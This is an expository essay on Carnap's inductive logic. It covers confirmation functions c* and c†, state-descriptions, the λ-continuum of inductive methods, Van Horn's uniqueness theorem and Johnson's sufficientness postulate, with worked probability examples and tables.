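# Carnap's inductive logic and the search for a single confirmation function

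## What Carnap wanted inductive logic to do

Inductive logic studies how strongly evidence supports a conclusion that goes beyond it. In deductive logic, the premises guarantee the conclusion. For example, if all the balls in an urn are red, the next ball drawn from it will be red. Most reasoning in science and daily life has no such guarantee. A meteorologist who forecasts rain from today's readings may be wrong even if the readings are accurate. Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970), a German-born philosopher and a leading member of the Vienna Circle, spent most of his time from 1942 until his death trying to find exact rules for such reasoning. He wanted a rule that takes any hypothesis and any evidence and returns a number, the degree to which the evidence supports the hypothesis. He began with one preferred rule, c*, and ended with a large family of them. Philosophers still dispute whether logic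 can single out one member of that family.

Carnap wanted inductive logic to set out rules for reasoning that people already did. In *Inductive Logic and Science* (1953), he compared the project to Aristotle's, since people had drawn deductive conclusions long before Aristotle wrote down the rules. He expected hypotheses to come from scientists' intuition and good luck, not from rules. Inductive logic was for examining a hypothesis once somebody had proposed it, and the scientist could then use the result as a guide, as a tourist uses a good map.

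Carnap expected inductive logic to guide decisions. On his account, an investor should list the possible outcomes of each action, multiply each gain by its degree of confirmation, add up the products and take the action with the largest sum. He noted that a more exact version would use the person's satisfaction instead of money. A small change in the degree of confirmation can change the decision. Suppose an investment gains 100 if demand rises and loses 50 if it does not. If the degree of confirmation for rising demand is 0.4, the estimated gain is 10, but if it is 0.3, the estimated loss is 5. Two investors with the same evidence but different rules for assigning degrees of confirmation could therefore make opposite decisions without either making an arithmetic mistake.

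### Conditional probability, and two meanings of the word

Each face of a fair die has probability 1/6. If we learn only that the number thrown is even, two, four and six remain, and the probability of a two rises to 1/3. In general, the probability of A given B is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of B; here that is 1/6 divided by 1/2. The result depends on the initial probabilities. If a loaded die has probability 1/2 of landing on two and 1/10 of landing on each other face, learning that the number is even raises the probability of a two to 5/7. Both dice satisfy the axioms of probability, which require that no probability is below 0, that a certainty has probability 1, and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction*, infinitely many probability functions are admissible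 for the throw of a die, and only one of them belongs to a fair die.

Carnap wrote c(h, e) for the probability of a hypothesis h given evidence e. A confirmation function is a rule that gives such a number for every pair of sentences h and e, provided e is consistent, and obeys the probability axioms.

Carnap thought that philosophers had long confused two kinds of probability, which he named in *On Inductive Logic* (1945). Probability1 is a relation between two sentences, the degree to which one confirms the other. Probability2 is the relative frequency of a property in the long run, which has to be found empirically. By 1953 he had refined his account of the empirical concept. If a die has probability 0.158 of showing an ace, he held, that is a physical fact about the die, like its mass or temperature. The observed frequency is a symptom of that fact, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer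 is a symptom of temperature. A longer run of throws measures the probability more precisely, but never with perfect precision.

Maher (2010), in *Explication of Inductive Probability*, illustrates the difference between physical and inductive probability with a coin known only to be either two-headed or two-tailed. The physical probability of heads is 0 or 1, depending on the coin, but the inductive probability of heads given this evidence is 1/2 in either case. If someone then sees a head on one side, the inductive probability given the enlarged evidence is 1, while 1/2 remains correct given the original evidence.

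Carnap therefore saw no real disagreement between Richard von Mises and Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability by frequencies, and Keynes and Harold Jeffreys, who took it to be a logical relation. He thought each side had a legitimate concept and was wrong only to reject the other's. His own work on inductive logic concerns probability1 throughout.

### Why a confirmation statement needs no testing

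Carnap held that a forecaster who says the probability of rain tomorrow (h) is 1/5 has made an incomplete statement until he adds the evidence (e), such as certain meteorological observations. We can test e by checking the past readings and h by waiting a day, but no observation can test the probability of h given e. Nobody will ever see, in Carnap's phrase, "a rain of probability 1/5". Some critics inferred that statements of probability1 are scientifically meaningless, whereas Carnap inferred that they are not about the weather. All the relevant empirical information is already in e, which need not be true, just as a syllogism can be valid with false premises. The sentence "c(h, e) = 1/5" is, if true, analytic, meaning that the rules of the language suffice to make it true, as they do for "no bachelor is married".

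This argument shows only that if there is a fact about how strongly e supports h, that fact is not empirical. It does not show that there is such a fact, or that it takes the form of a single number.

Carnap constructed a confirmation function from state-descriptions, which are complete statements of which individuals have which of the language's basic properties. A language with two individuals, the first and second balls drawn from an urn, and one property, red, has four state-descriptions. Each state-description gets a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. The requirement that no weight be zero is called regularity. The probability of any sentence is the sum of the weights of the state-descriptions in which it is true. As with the die, c(h, e) is the probability of h and e together divided by the probability of e. Here are three possible sets of weights, invented for illustration,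 with the value each gives to "the second ball is red" on the evidence "the first ball is red".

| Function | Both red | Only first red | Only second red | Neither red | c(second red, first red) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Slow | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Contrary | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

All three functions start with a probability of 1/2 that the second ball is red. A red first ball raises that probability a good deal on the fast function, raises it a little on the slow one, and lowers it on the contrary one. The values in the last column follow by arithmetic, and no further draws from the urn could refute them.

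The construction also shows that inductive logic, unlike deductive logic, needs weights for the state-descriptions. The sentence e entails h when h is true in every state-description in which e is true. But to say that e confirms h to degree four fifths, one must first decide how much each state-description counts. Carnap said explicitly that the number "depends on what particular m-function has been chosen", where m is his letter for the weights. He also pointed out that requiring positive weights and the axioms settles the value of c only in special cases where it is 0 or 1.

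The economist John Maynard Keynes had set the precedent in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), where he treated probability as partial entailment. For example, p does not entail "p and q", but it entails part of it. Keynes held that the degree of such a relation is as objective as deduction, and that people see these relations through "logical intuition". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Frank Ramsey replied that he did not perceive them and would need an argument. Carnap's explicit definitions avoid the appeal to a special faculty, but he then has to defend the definitions.

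When a person knows many things besides e, c(h, e) is a poor guide to how confident they should be in h. Carnap therefore required anyone applying inductive logic to use their total relevant evidence as e. The resulting probability limits the odds at which they can reasonably bet on h. Someone whose total evidence gives rain a probability of 1/5, for example, should not bet on it at odds higher than 1 to 4.

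### Explication

The word "probable" was in use long before Carnap, so he had to justify defining it. He did so through explication, the replacement of a vague concept by an exact one. The first step is to clarify which use of the old concept is meant, and here Carnap distinguished probability1 from probability2. The second is to judge the proposed replacement by four standards. It should be similar enough to the old concept to replace it in the uses that matter. It should also be exact, with explicit rules, and fruitful, so that people can use it to state general laws or prove theorems. If several candidates meet these standards about equally well, the simpler one is better.

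Similarity can give way to the other standards. Carnap's example was the word "fish", which in common speech once included whales. Zoologists excluded them because the narrower concept was more useful, and nobody now thinks they got the word wrong. Temperature in degrees likewise departs from the everyday use of "warm" but is more useful to scientists.

All four standards are matters of degree, so an explication can be better or worse for a purpose without being the correct one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, no replacement for a concept can be the correct one, just as no choice of language can be. In his main book on the subject, *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap did not claim that c* was perfectly adequate or the only adequate function. He was content if it improved on earlier proposals.

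Peter Strawson, an Oxford philosopher of ordinary language, objected in 1963 that replacing a concept changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap replied that the original problem often comes from loose wording, and that this becomes clear in a more precise language. His reply seems right for some puzzles, but probability raises a different difficulty, because "I don't know" is a common and perfectly clear answer to questions about it. Maher, who defends Carnap by appealing to explication, grants that many ordinary probabilities have no numerical value, such as the probability, given what he knows, that humans evolved in Africa. Where ordinary judgment supplies no number, we cannot choose between 0.8 and 0.6 by similarity to ordinary judgment. We can still rule out the contrary function this way, since most people expect one red ball to count in favour of another.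 Any further choice has to rest on simplicity and fruitfulness, and two candidates may do equally well on both.

### Three claims

When Carnap or a critic of his discusses whether logic fixes probability, any of three claims may be at stake.

(a) Once someone has defined a confirmation function, its values follow without any empirical facts.

(b) The requirements of rationality pick out one confirmation function for a given language.

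(c) They do so whatever language is used, so that the choice of vocabulary makes no difference to the result.

Claim (a) is easy to satisfy. Maher calls a function logical if all true sentences that give its particular values are analytic, and any fully defined function passes this test. The philosopher Alan Hájek had objected that the choice of λ, the parameter that sets how slowly a confirmation function moves towards the observed frequency, is arbitrary, and that this undermines the claim to a logical concept. Maher answers that the function would be logical in Carnap's sense even if the choice were arbitrary. He is right about (a), but the contrary function in the table is logical in the same sense, and nobody would want to plan by it. Hannes Leitgeb and André Carus, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2020), treat Maher's condition only as a necessary one,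 and add that a logical function must not depend on which individual is which. The contrary function meets that condition too, because it gives "only first red" and "only second red" the same weight.

So the dispute is about the other two. In 1950 Carnap plainly hoped for (b), since he described his task as "narrowing the class of c-functions and finally selecting one of them". The available tool was the old principle of indifference, by which possibilities are equally probable when no known reason favours one of them. Carnap rejected its general form because it leads to contradictions, but he thought there was something sound in the principle. Critics usually complain that it derives knowledge from ignorance. He answered that a statement of equal probability makes no claim about the world and expresses only that the evidence is symmetrical between the possibilities.

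Fitelson, in *Inductive Logic*, finds this answer empty. To say that evidence does not favour any of several possibilities, one must already have a way to measure how far evidence favours something. If the measure is conditional probability, then "the evidence favours none of them" means that their probabilities are equal, and the principle selects nothing. The objection applies to the idea that symmetry alone will supply the weights, but not to every appeal to symmetry, since one can see that two balls play the same part in a sentence without measuring any support. Fitelson proposes to stop looking for a privileged function and to state degrees of support relative to a chosen one, as physicists state velocities relative to a frame of reference. This keeps (a) but gives up (b), and it would not help anyone who wants logic to vindicate the uniqueness thesis, the view that a body of evidence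 makes exactly one degree of belief in a proposition rational.

Claim (c) is stronger still. Suppose that (b) held because rationality required equal starting probabilities for all the kinds that a language distinguishes. A book has a cover of unknown colour. In a language whose only kinds are "red" and "not red", the probability of a red cover is 1/2. In a language with "red", "green", "blue" and "some other colour", it is 1/4. Each language has exactly one function, yet the two functions give different probabilities for the same book on the same evidence. Carnap accepted such relativity in 1950, when he wrote that degree of confirmation is relative to the language system as well as to the evidence, and he held on principle that no language is uniquely right. Maher maintains that Carnap's last system avoids the problem, because it assigns probabilities to propositions instead of sentences,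 and the starting probability of red does not change when someone subdivides the other colours. Somebody must still decide which properties are basic, though, and Maher allows that Carnap's directions for doing so were informal guidance.

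## The first system and its preferred function

The weights on state-descriptions determine every value of a confirmation function, so Carnap needed a way to choose them. A small language with one property, B ("black"), and names for four balls, a, b, c and d, illustrates his approach. "Ba" means that a is black. (In "c(h, e)" the letter c still stands for the confirmation function.) According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap required that different names refer to different individuals and that the basic sentences be logically independent, so here the colour of one ball neither entails nor excludes any colour for another.

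Each of the four balls is either black or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 state-descriptions, such as "Ba and Bb and Bc and not-Bd". These fall into five groups according to how many balls are black. Each group corresponds to a structure-description, which states how many balls are black but not which ones. For example, "Exactly three balls are black" holds in four state-descriptions, since any of the four balls could be the one that isn't black.

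### Regularity and symmetry

The weights apply before there is any evidence, so a weight of zero, which regularity forbids, would rule out a possible world permanently. For example, if "all four are black" had zero weight, then after three black balls the probability that the fourth is black would be 0.

Symmetry requires state-descriptions with the same structure to have the same weight. In a 1950 passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap argued that if we know only that balls a and b are black, the probability that c is black must equal the probability that d is, whatever that probability is, because the evidence contains nothing about either. He compared this with deduction, where a valid argument about c stays valid if we replace c with d throughout. Carnap also thought that earlier writers had taken symmetry for granted, because their theorems mention only how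 many things people observed and never which ones. The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson had stated the requirement in 1924, and Carnap had read the passage, taken notes on it and forgotten it. Philosophers disagree about whether symmetry belongs to logic or is an assumption about the things observed.

Symmetry alone determines some probabilities. If we know that exactly three of the four balls are black, four state-descriptions remain, all with the same weight, and ball a is black in three of them. The probability that a is black is therefore 3/4, and Carnap noted that the result is the same for every symmetrical function. He called an inference of this kind, from a population to a sample, a direct inference.

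Prediction is different. Suppose that a, b and c have turned out black. Only two state-descriptions are left, one in which d is black too and one in which it is not. Let p be the weight of "all four are black" and q the weight of "exactly three are black". Symmetry splits q equally among four state-descriptions, so

c(Bd, Ba and Bb and Bc) = p / (p + q/4).

If p is 0.4 and q is 0.1, the result is about 0.94. But we could instead give the structures with four, three, two, one and no black balls the weights 0.02, 0.4, 0.16, 0.4 and 0.02. These weights are positive, add up to 1 and treat all balls alike, yet drawing three black balls lowers the probability that the fourth is black from 1/2 to 1/6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem, proved in 1971, that on a regular and symmetrical function a black ball can never make the next one less likely to be black. The theorem assumes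 an unlimited supply of balls, and it still allows a function on which past observations make no difference. Symmetry reduces the sixteen weights to five, which must add up to 1, so four are still free.

### Two ways to fill the gap

The obvious proposal is to give all sixteen state-descriptions the same weight, 1/16, because before we look at any balls we have no reason to think one complete description of them more probable than another. Carnap called the resulting function c_w in 1945 and c† in 1950, and he believed Ludwig Wittgenstein had meant it in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*. Kaneko (2012), in *Carnap's Thought on Inductive Logic*, explains the connection through truth-tables. Each state-description is a row of the table, and under c† the weight of a sentence depends only on the number of rows in which it is true.

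For the fourth ball, c† gives 1/16 divided by 2/16, which is 1/2, the same value as before we had seen any ball. Carnap worked out a larger case, in which a hundred individuals have been observed and one has not. The value for the last one is 1/2 whether all hundred had the property, or fifty, or none. He wrote that to adopt this function would be "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

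His own choice, c*, gives equal weight to the five structure-descriptions and then divides each share equally among the state-descriptions in the group.

| Number of black balls | State-descriptions | Weight of the structure, c† | Weight of the structure, c* | Weight of each state-description, c† | Weight of each state-description, c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
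| Three | 4 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| Two | 6 | 3/8 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
| One | 4 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| None | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

Under c* the evidence "Ba and Bb and Bc" has weight 1/5 + 1/20 = 1/4, and the part of it in which d is also black has weight 1/5. The probability that d is black is therefore 4/5. With each black ball observed, the probability that the next will be black rises, from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. If the third ball had not been black, the probability that the fourth is black would have been 1/20 divided by (1/20 + 1/30), or 3/5.

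The function c† gives every state-description equal weight, while c* gives equal weight to every possible number of black balls. With four balls, c† makes having two black balls six times as probable as having four, because there are six ways to have two. Under c*, each number has probability 1/5, which the six ways of having two must share. A state-description in which all the balls are alike then weighs six times as much as one that is half black. With ten balls, the weights are 1/11 and 1/2772, a ratio of 252 to 1. The function c* therefore favours uniform worlds, and under it a run of black balls raises the probability that the next one will be black.

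### The formula for c*

Carnap's formula covers any number of kinds. Suppose a language has two basic properties, "red" and "round". An individual can be red and round, red but not round, round but not red, or neither, so the language has four kinds. A language with p basic properties has 2^p kinds. Carnap called these kinds Q-properties. They are the most specific descriptions the language allows, and every individual has exactly one of them. The language of the four balls has only two, black and not black.

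Let k be the number of kinds, s the number of individuals observed and s_i the number of those that were of kind i. Then the value of c* for the hypothesis that the next individual is of kind i is

(s_i + 1) / (s + k).

The formula follows from counting. c* gives a full description of s individuals a weight equal to the product of the factorials of the numbers in each kind, multiplied by (k − 1)! and divided by (s + k − 1)!. Adding one more individual of kind i multiplies the numerator by s_i + 1 and the denominator by s + k. The probability that the next individual is of kind i is the ratio of the new weight to the old, (s_i + 1)/(s + k). For three black balls out of three, it is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 4/5, as before.

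Many properties cover more than one kind. "Red" covers two of the four kinds above, and "red or round" covers three. Carnap called the number of kinds covered the width of the property, w. If s_M of the s observed individuals have a property M of width w, the probability that the next one has it is

(s_M + w) / (s + k).

Before any observation, the function gives a property the value w/k, where k is the number of kinds the vocabulary can distinguish and w is the number of those kinds the property covers. If red and round are the only basic properties, "red and round" starts at 1/4, "red" at 1/2 and "red or round" at 3/4. If the first three things we see are all red and round, the values rise to 4/7, 5/7 and 6/7. These values depend on the vocabulary, since one more basic property would double k.

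The formula is also a weighted average of the starting value w/k and the observed frequency s_M/s, with the starting value counting as much as k observations. In the example with four balls, the starting value of 1/2 has weight 2/5 and the observed frequency of 1 has weight 3/5, which again gives 4/5. As the sample grows, the observed frequency gets nearly all the weight. Carnap later made the weight of the starting value adjustable, which made c* one member of the λ family.

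Two older rules give simpler answers. The first, which Hans Reichenbach defended, takes the observed frequency as the probability. After three black balls out of three, it gives the next one probability 1, which Carnap found hardly acceptable. The second, Laplace's rule of succession, gives (s_M + 1)/(s + 2) for any property. It agrees with c* when there are only two kinds, but leads to a contradiction when there are more. Before any observation, it would give 1/2 each to "red and round", "red but not round" and "round but not red", so the probabilities of three mutually exclusive properties would add up to 3/2. c* avoids this contradiction by taking the width of each property into account.

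Keynes had raised another objection to Laplace, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The usual derivation starts with an event whose probability is unknown, treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and ends by giving the same event a starting probability of 1/2. Keynes thought this inconsistent. It need not be if the unknown quantity is a physical probability and the 1/2 is an inductive one, as with the two-headed or two-tailed coin. The function c* also gives 1/2, but without using an unknown probability.

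### What Carnap said for c*

Carnap's definition required symmetry and gave structure-descriptions equal weight. He thought the reasons for symmetry were "good and even compelling", but he claimed no such reasons for the equal weighting. An older writer would have appealed to the principle of indifference. Carnap considered that invalid here because structure-descriptions, unlike the names of individuals, differ conspicuously in their logical features, as "all four are black" and "exactly two are black" do. He said the definition was simple, but that simplicity was not a sufficient reason either, and that only the definition's consequences could justify it.

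c* gives some weight to analogy. If we know only that one thing is red, c* gives a value of 1/2 to the hypothesis that it is also round. If we also know that another thing is both red and round, the value rises to 2/3. Carnap thought a modest increase was right, since a single analogy is weak support. He noted that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had tried to prove from her axioms that there is any increase at all, without success.

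c* also gives weight to varied evidence. Ernest Nagel had doubted that any numerical degree of confirmation could reflect both the number of favourable instances and their variety. He gave nine examples, and Carnap calculated how much each would raise the c* of a law. Under Carnap's assumptions about the law's form, 100 instances divided equally between two kinds raised it more than four times as much as 200 instances divided into 198 and 2. An experimenter would also favour the more varied evidence. This result is more impressive than the predictions for balls because it is hard to guess from the definition of c*.

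The function c* handled universal laws less well. If all s balls seen so far are black and there are N in total, the c* of "all the balls are black" is (s + 1)/(N + 1). After a hundred black balls out of a million, it is about 0.0001, and for an infinite universe it is 0 whatever we have observed. Yet scientists call laws well confirmed. Carnap replied that an engineer who relies on a law of mechanics is betting only on his bridge, or perhaps on all the bridges that anyone will build in the next thousand years, and not on every instance in all space and time. The confirmation of the next instance is therefore what matters, and after a hundred black balls it is 101/102. This explains why we can act on laws without believing them, but a physicist may well want to give the law itself a positive probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the zero as one of the problems with Carnap's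 account, and later systems, beginning with Jaakko Hintikka's in 1966, avoid it.

Carnap saw the tendency of c* to favour uniform worlds as another advantage. Philosophers had tried to justify induction by a principle that nature is uniform, but that principle is a claim about the world and itself needs support. Carnap thought an analytic statement about degrees of confirmation could replace it. But it is equally analytic that c† has no such tendency, so we are left without a reason to adopt one function over the other. In 1945 Carnap described constructing an inductive logic as only a preliminary step towards solving the problem of induction. He compared his system with Euclid's geometry, which people accepted because it made their vague beliefs about space exact, long before Gauss asked whether it was true.

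Agreement with ordinary beliefs is a good reason to reject c†, but it is not enough to choose between close rivals, as the choice between 0.8 and 0.6 showed. One rival to c* gives the structures with four, three, two, one and no black balls the weights 5/35, 8/35, 9/35, 8/35 and 5/35. It is symmetrical, and it gives black a probability of 1/2 at the start and 5/7 after three black balls. Carnap conceded that customary thinking is too vague to test every value. He also pointed out that infinitely many rules approach the true frequency in the long run, which Reichenbach had claimed as a virtue of his own rule. Carnap wanted a stricter test, perhaps the total winnings of someone betting by the rule, but he could not formulate one exactly.

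In 1950 Carnap did not claim that c* was perfectly adequate, "let alone that it is the only adequate one", and he allowed that people might find better functions.

### Van Horn's uniqueness theorem

If the consequences of a function cannot single it out, perhaps general requirements on inductive logic can. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, set out to extend propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", to degrees of plausibility. He did not assume that these degrees are numbers, or even that one can always compare two of them. He asked only that four features of ordinary logic survive the extension:

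1. Replacing the premise or the conclusion with a logically equivalent sentence makes no difference.
2. Defining a new symbol makes no difference to sentences that do not contain it.
3. Adding consistent information that shares no symbol with the premise or the conclusion makes no difference.
4. If, given the premise, A implies B but B does not imply A, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

From these requirements, Van Horn proved that degrees of plausibility must behave like probabilities, and he derived their values. The plausibility of A on premise X is the number of truth assignments (rows of the truth-table) that make both A and X true, divided by the number that make X true. The first two requirements reduce every question to a standard form, in which exactly one of n alternatives is true and we ask whether it is among the first m. The third ensures that only the fraction m/n matters,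 because adding an unrelated list of alternatives multiplies m and n by the same number. The fourth ensures that different fractions give different plausibilities.

The truth assignments for the sentences Ba, Bb, Bc and Bd are the sixteen state-descriptions, so the unique function is c†. If the premise is only "Ba and Bb and Bc", two state-descriptions remain, and d is black in one of them, so the probability that d is black is 1/2. Van Horn remarks that c† is the one function that Carnap explicitly rejected.

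The conflict comes from the third requirement. Propositional logic treats Ba and Bd as two unrelated symbols, like p and q. The statements about the three observed balls then share no symbol with Bd, so they count as irrelevant to it, and its probability must stay at 1/2. Under c* the probability rises to 4/5, which violates the requirement. A defender of Carnap can answer that Ba and Bd share the property B, and that inductive logic has to decide whether one ball's being black bears on whether another is. Ba alone never helps to deduce Bd, but it is much less obvious that Ba never makes Bd more plausible.

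Van Horn thinks that Carnap left out of the premise the background information that makes learning from experience possible, and he shows how to put it in. He chooses a large number K and adds to the premise that exactly one of the hypotheses "the share of black is 0/K", "1/K", and so on up to "K/K" is true. He also adds that each ball is in one of K hidden states, numbered from 1 to K, and that if the share is k/K, a ball is black in the first k states and not black in the others.

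Every truth assignment that satisfies this enlarged premise still counts equally. The hypotheses about the share are therefore equally probable initially, since each allows the same number of ticket combinations. But a high share allows many more combinations in which a, b and c are all black than a low one does, so drawing three black balls makes a high share more probable, and therefore also a black fourth ball. With K = 10 the probability that d is black is about 0.84, and with K = 100 it is about 0.804. As K grows, it approaches 4/5, the value given by c*.

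Without background information, the theorem gives the same probabilities as c†, and with the right background information it gives probabilities as close as we like to those of c*. Carnap's choice among weights thus becomes a choice among premises. Van Horn also shows how to approximate any continuous distribution over the unknown share, and one that favours middling shares would give the 5/7 of the rival function above. He quotes the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who held that different inductive rules correspond to different prior information and that there is no general inductive rule. A person who knows that all shares are equally probable should use something like c*. Carnap, however, wanted a starting point for people without that knowledge, and for them the theorem gives 1/2 after any number of black balls.

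## The continuum of inductive methods

Carnap arrived at c* by deciding how much weight to give each structure-description. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), he instead asked what the probability of the next observation should depend on. His answer has one free parameter, λ, and each value of λ gives a different confirmation function. Both c* and c† belong to this family, and Reichenbach's rule of following the observed frequency is a limiting case.

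### The λ-condition

Suppose someone has seen five sixes in thirty throws of a die and must judge the probability of a six on the next throw. Maher observes that people usually consider the number of throws and the number of sixes, and ignore how the other twenty-five throws came out. The λ-condition makes this a rule by requiring that the probability that the next individual is of kind i depend only on s, the number observed, and s_i, the number of those that were of kind i. Symmetry already makes the order of the throws irrelevant, and the λ-condition also makes it irrelevant how the remaining throws divide among the other five faces.

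In the 1952 system all kinds start with the same probability, 1/k. The value for the next individual is then

c = (s_i + λ/k) / (s + λ).

One can think of λ as a number of imaginary observations, made before the real ones and spread evenly over the k kinds. In the language with "red" and "round", which has four kinds, setting λ to 2 gives each kind half an imaginary observation. If the first three things we see are all red and round, the probability that the next one will be too is 3.5/5, or 0.7. Under c* it was 4/7, about 0.57.

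We can write this, like the formula for c*, as a weighted average:

c = [s/(s + λ)] × (s_i/s) + [λ/(s + λ)] × (1/k).

The observed frequency and the starting value have equal weight when s = λ. So λ is the number of observations needed to move the probability halfway from its starting value to the observed frequency.

The next table shows the effect for two kinds of ball, black and not black, after nine out of ten have been black and after ninety out of a hundred have.

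| λ | Weight of the observed frequency after 10 balls | Next ball black, after 9 of 10 | Next ball black, after 90 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| infinite | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Someone who uses λ = 1 and someone who uses λ = 10 assign probabilities that differ by 0.16 after ten balls and by 0.03 after a hundred. The probabilities of any two people with finite values of λ will get as close as we like if they see enough balls. But the number of balls needed depends on their values of λ, and no finite sample brings every such pair within, say, 0.1 of each other.

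### Familiar functions in the family

Setting λ = 0 gives Reichenbach's rule, under which the second ball is certain to be black if the first was. The state-description "the first ball is black and the second is not" therefore has zero weight, which violates regularity. The formula also gives no starting value, since it becomes 0/0 when s is 0.

Setting λ = k gives (s_i + 1)/(s + k), which is c*. The value of λ for c* therefore depends on the language: it is 2 with two kinds, 4 with four, and 1024 with ten basic properties. As a result, learning under c* is slower when the vocabulary is richer. If all ten observed individuals have been of one kind, the probability under c* that the next one is also of that kind is 11/12, or about 0.92, when there are two kinds, but only about 0.01 when there are 1024. If λ is 2 in both languages, the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.83. The starting value 1/k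 still depends on the vocabulary, but the speed of learning no longer does.

As λ grows without limit, the observed frequency loses its weight and the value approaches 1/k whatever the evidence. The limiting function is c†.

Some functions from earlier examples also belong to the continuum. The rival to c* that gave 5/7 after three black balls has λ = 4, and the "fast" and "slow" functions for two balls have λ = 2/3 and λ = 4. To find a structure's weight, we multiply the successive probabilities in one of its sequences, then multiply the result by the number of its sequences. For four balls and λ = 1, the structures with four, three, two, one and no black balls have weights 105/384, 60/384, 54/384, 60/384 and 105/384, whereas c* gives each of them 1/5. Uniform worlds therefore get more weight than under c* when λ is below k, and less when λ is above k.

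### Why the conditions force the formula

If there are more than two kinds, the formula is the only one that satisfies the conditions. Zabell (1984) gives a complete proof in *Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate*, and the proof's main steps can be illustrated with coloured balls.

With balls of three kinds, red, blue and green, one sample of ten might have five red, one blue and four green, and another might have six red, no blue and four green. By the λ-condition, green has the same probability of coming next in both cases, because both samples have ten balls and four green ones. The three probabilities must add up to 1, so the increase in red's probability when its count goes from five to six equals the decrease in blue's when its count goes from one to zero.

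If a sample of two red, one blue and seven green balls is changed to three red, no blue and seven green, blue again goes from one ball to none, so its probability falls by the same amount as before. The probability of red therefore rises as much in going from two balls to three as in going from five to six. Since we can always adjust the number of green balls to keep the sample size the same, every extra red ball raises the probability of red by the same amount. The probability of a kind is thus a constant plus a fixed amount for each ball of that kind.

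Regularity makes the constant positive, because a colour that nobody has seen yet must keep some probability. If the fixed amount is zero, the observations make no difference and we have c†. Otherwise, because the probabilities add up to 1, dividing through by that amount gives (s_i + a)/(s + ka), where the number a is the same for every kind because the 1952 system treats the kinds alike. Writing λ for ka gives Carnap's formula.

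So far this holds only for samples of ten. Samples of eleven might need a different number, a′, but symmetry rules this out. If all ten balls were blue, drawing red then blue must be as probable as drawing blue then red. Setting the two products equal and cancelling common factors gives a(10 + a′) = (10 + a)a′, which is true only if a = a′. The same argument applies to every sample size and the next.

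If the supply of individuals is unlimited, λ must also be positive. Zabell points out that a negative value describes drawing without replacement from an urn of known contents. If the urn holds two black and two white balls, then λ = −4, and after one black ball the formula gives the correct probability of 1/3 for a second. The "contrary" function for two balls, on which a red first ball made a red second one less likely, also fits the formula, with λ = −8/3. But a negative λ fails once the sample is large enough. With a third ball, the contrary function would have to give red a probability of −1 after two red ones.

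With only two kinds, the first step of the proof fails because there is no green to make up the difference. Every symmetrical function then satisfies the λ-condition, since whoever knows that seven balls out of ten were black also knows that three were not. Some of these functions lie outside Carnap's family, and Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) discuss a good example in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*. Give probability 1/4 to "all balls are black", 1/4 to "no balls are black", and let c* apply with the remaining 1/2. After three balls of which none, one, two or three were black, the probability that the next is black is 1/15, 2/5, 3/5 or 14/15. The steps between these values are 1/3, 1/5 and 1/3, so the values do not lie on a straight line, whereas those in Carnap's family do. For two kinds we therefore have to assume the straight line. This extra assumption is harder to defend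 than the λ-condition, since few people have any opinion on whether the third black ball should count for as much as the second.

### Johnson's priority

The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson stated the symmetry requirement before Carnap and also arrived at this theorem first. In 1924 he assumed that all possible counts of the kinds are equally probable, which is Carnap's equal weighting of structure-descriptions, and derived the formula for c*. Dissatisfied with that assumption, he replaced it with a more general one, now called "Johnson's sufficientness postulate", which is the λ-condition. The statistician I. J. Good coined the word "sufficientness" to avoid confusion with the technical term "sufficiency".

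Camerlenghi and Favaro (2021), in *On Johnson's "sufficientness" postulates for features-sampling models*, date Johnson's result to the 1920s, but his proof appeared only in 1932, after his death, as a sketch with several gaps. According to Zabell, the main gap was Johnson's unproved assumption that each further ball of a kind raises that kind's probability. This assumption follows from the other conditions when the sequence is infinite and the observations are not independent.

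Few people referred to Johnson's work before Good used it in 1965, although Johnson had taught Keynes and Ramsey. The philosopher C. D. Broad reviewed the 1924 appendix as very good mathematics and "very bad probability". Carnap thus repeated both of Johnson's steps without knowing it, c* in 1945 and the wider family in 1952. He also took longer to reach the proof. In 1952 he assumed both the λ-condition and the formula, and his collaborator John Kemeny soon showed that they are equivalent for more than two kinds. Carnap published the case of two kinds, with its assumption of a straight line, in a 1959 book with Wolfgang Stegmüller.

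Johnson and Carnap arrived independently at the same family, which is some evidence that the λ-condition is natural but weaker evidence that rationality requires it. Johnson himself thought that a logician who proposes such a postulate must carefully state the conditions under which it has practical value.

### An unknown chance

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti arrived at the same functions by a different method. His representation theorem concerns symmetrical functions over an endless sequence of individuals. Anyone whose probabilities are symmetrical in this way has exactly the probabilities of someone who thinks that each ball has the same fixed chance of being black, independently of the others, but does not know what that chance is.

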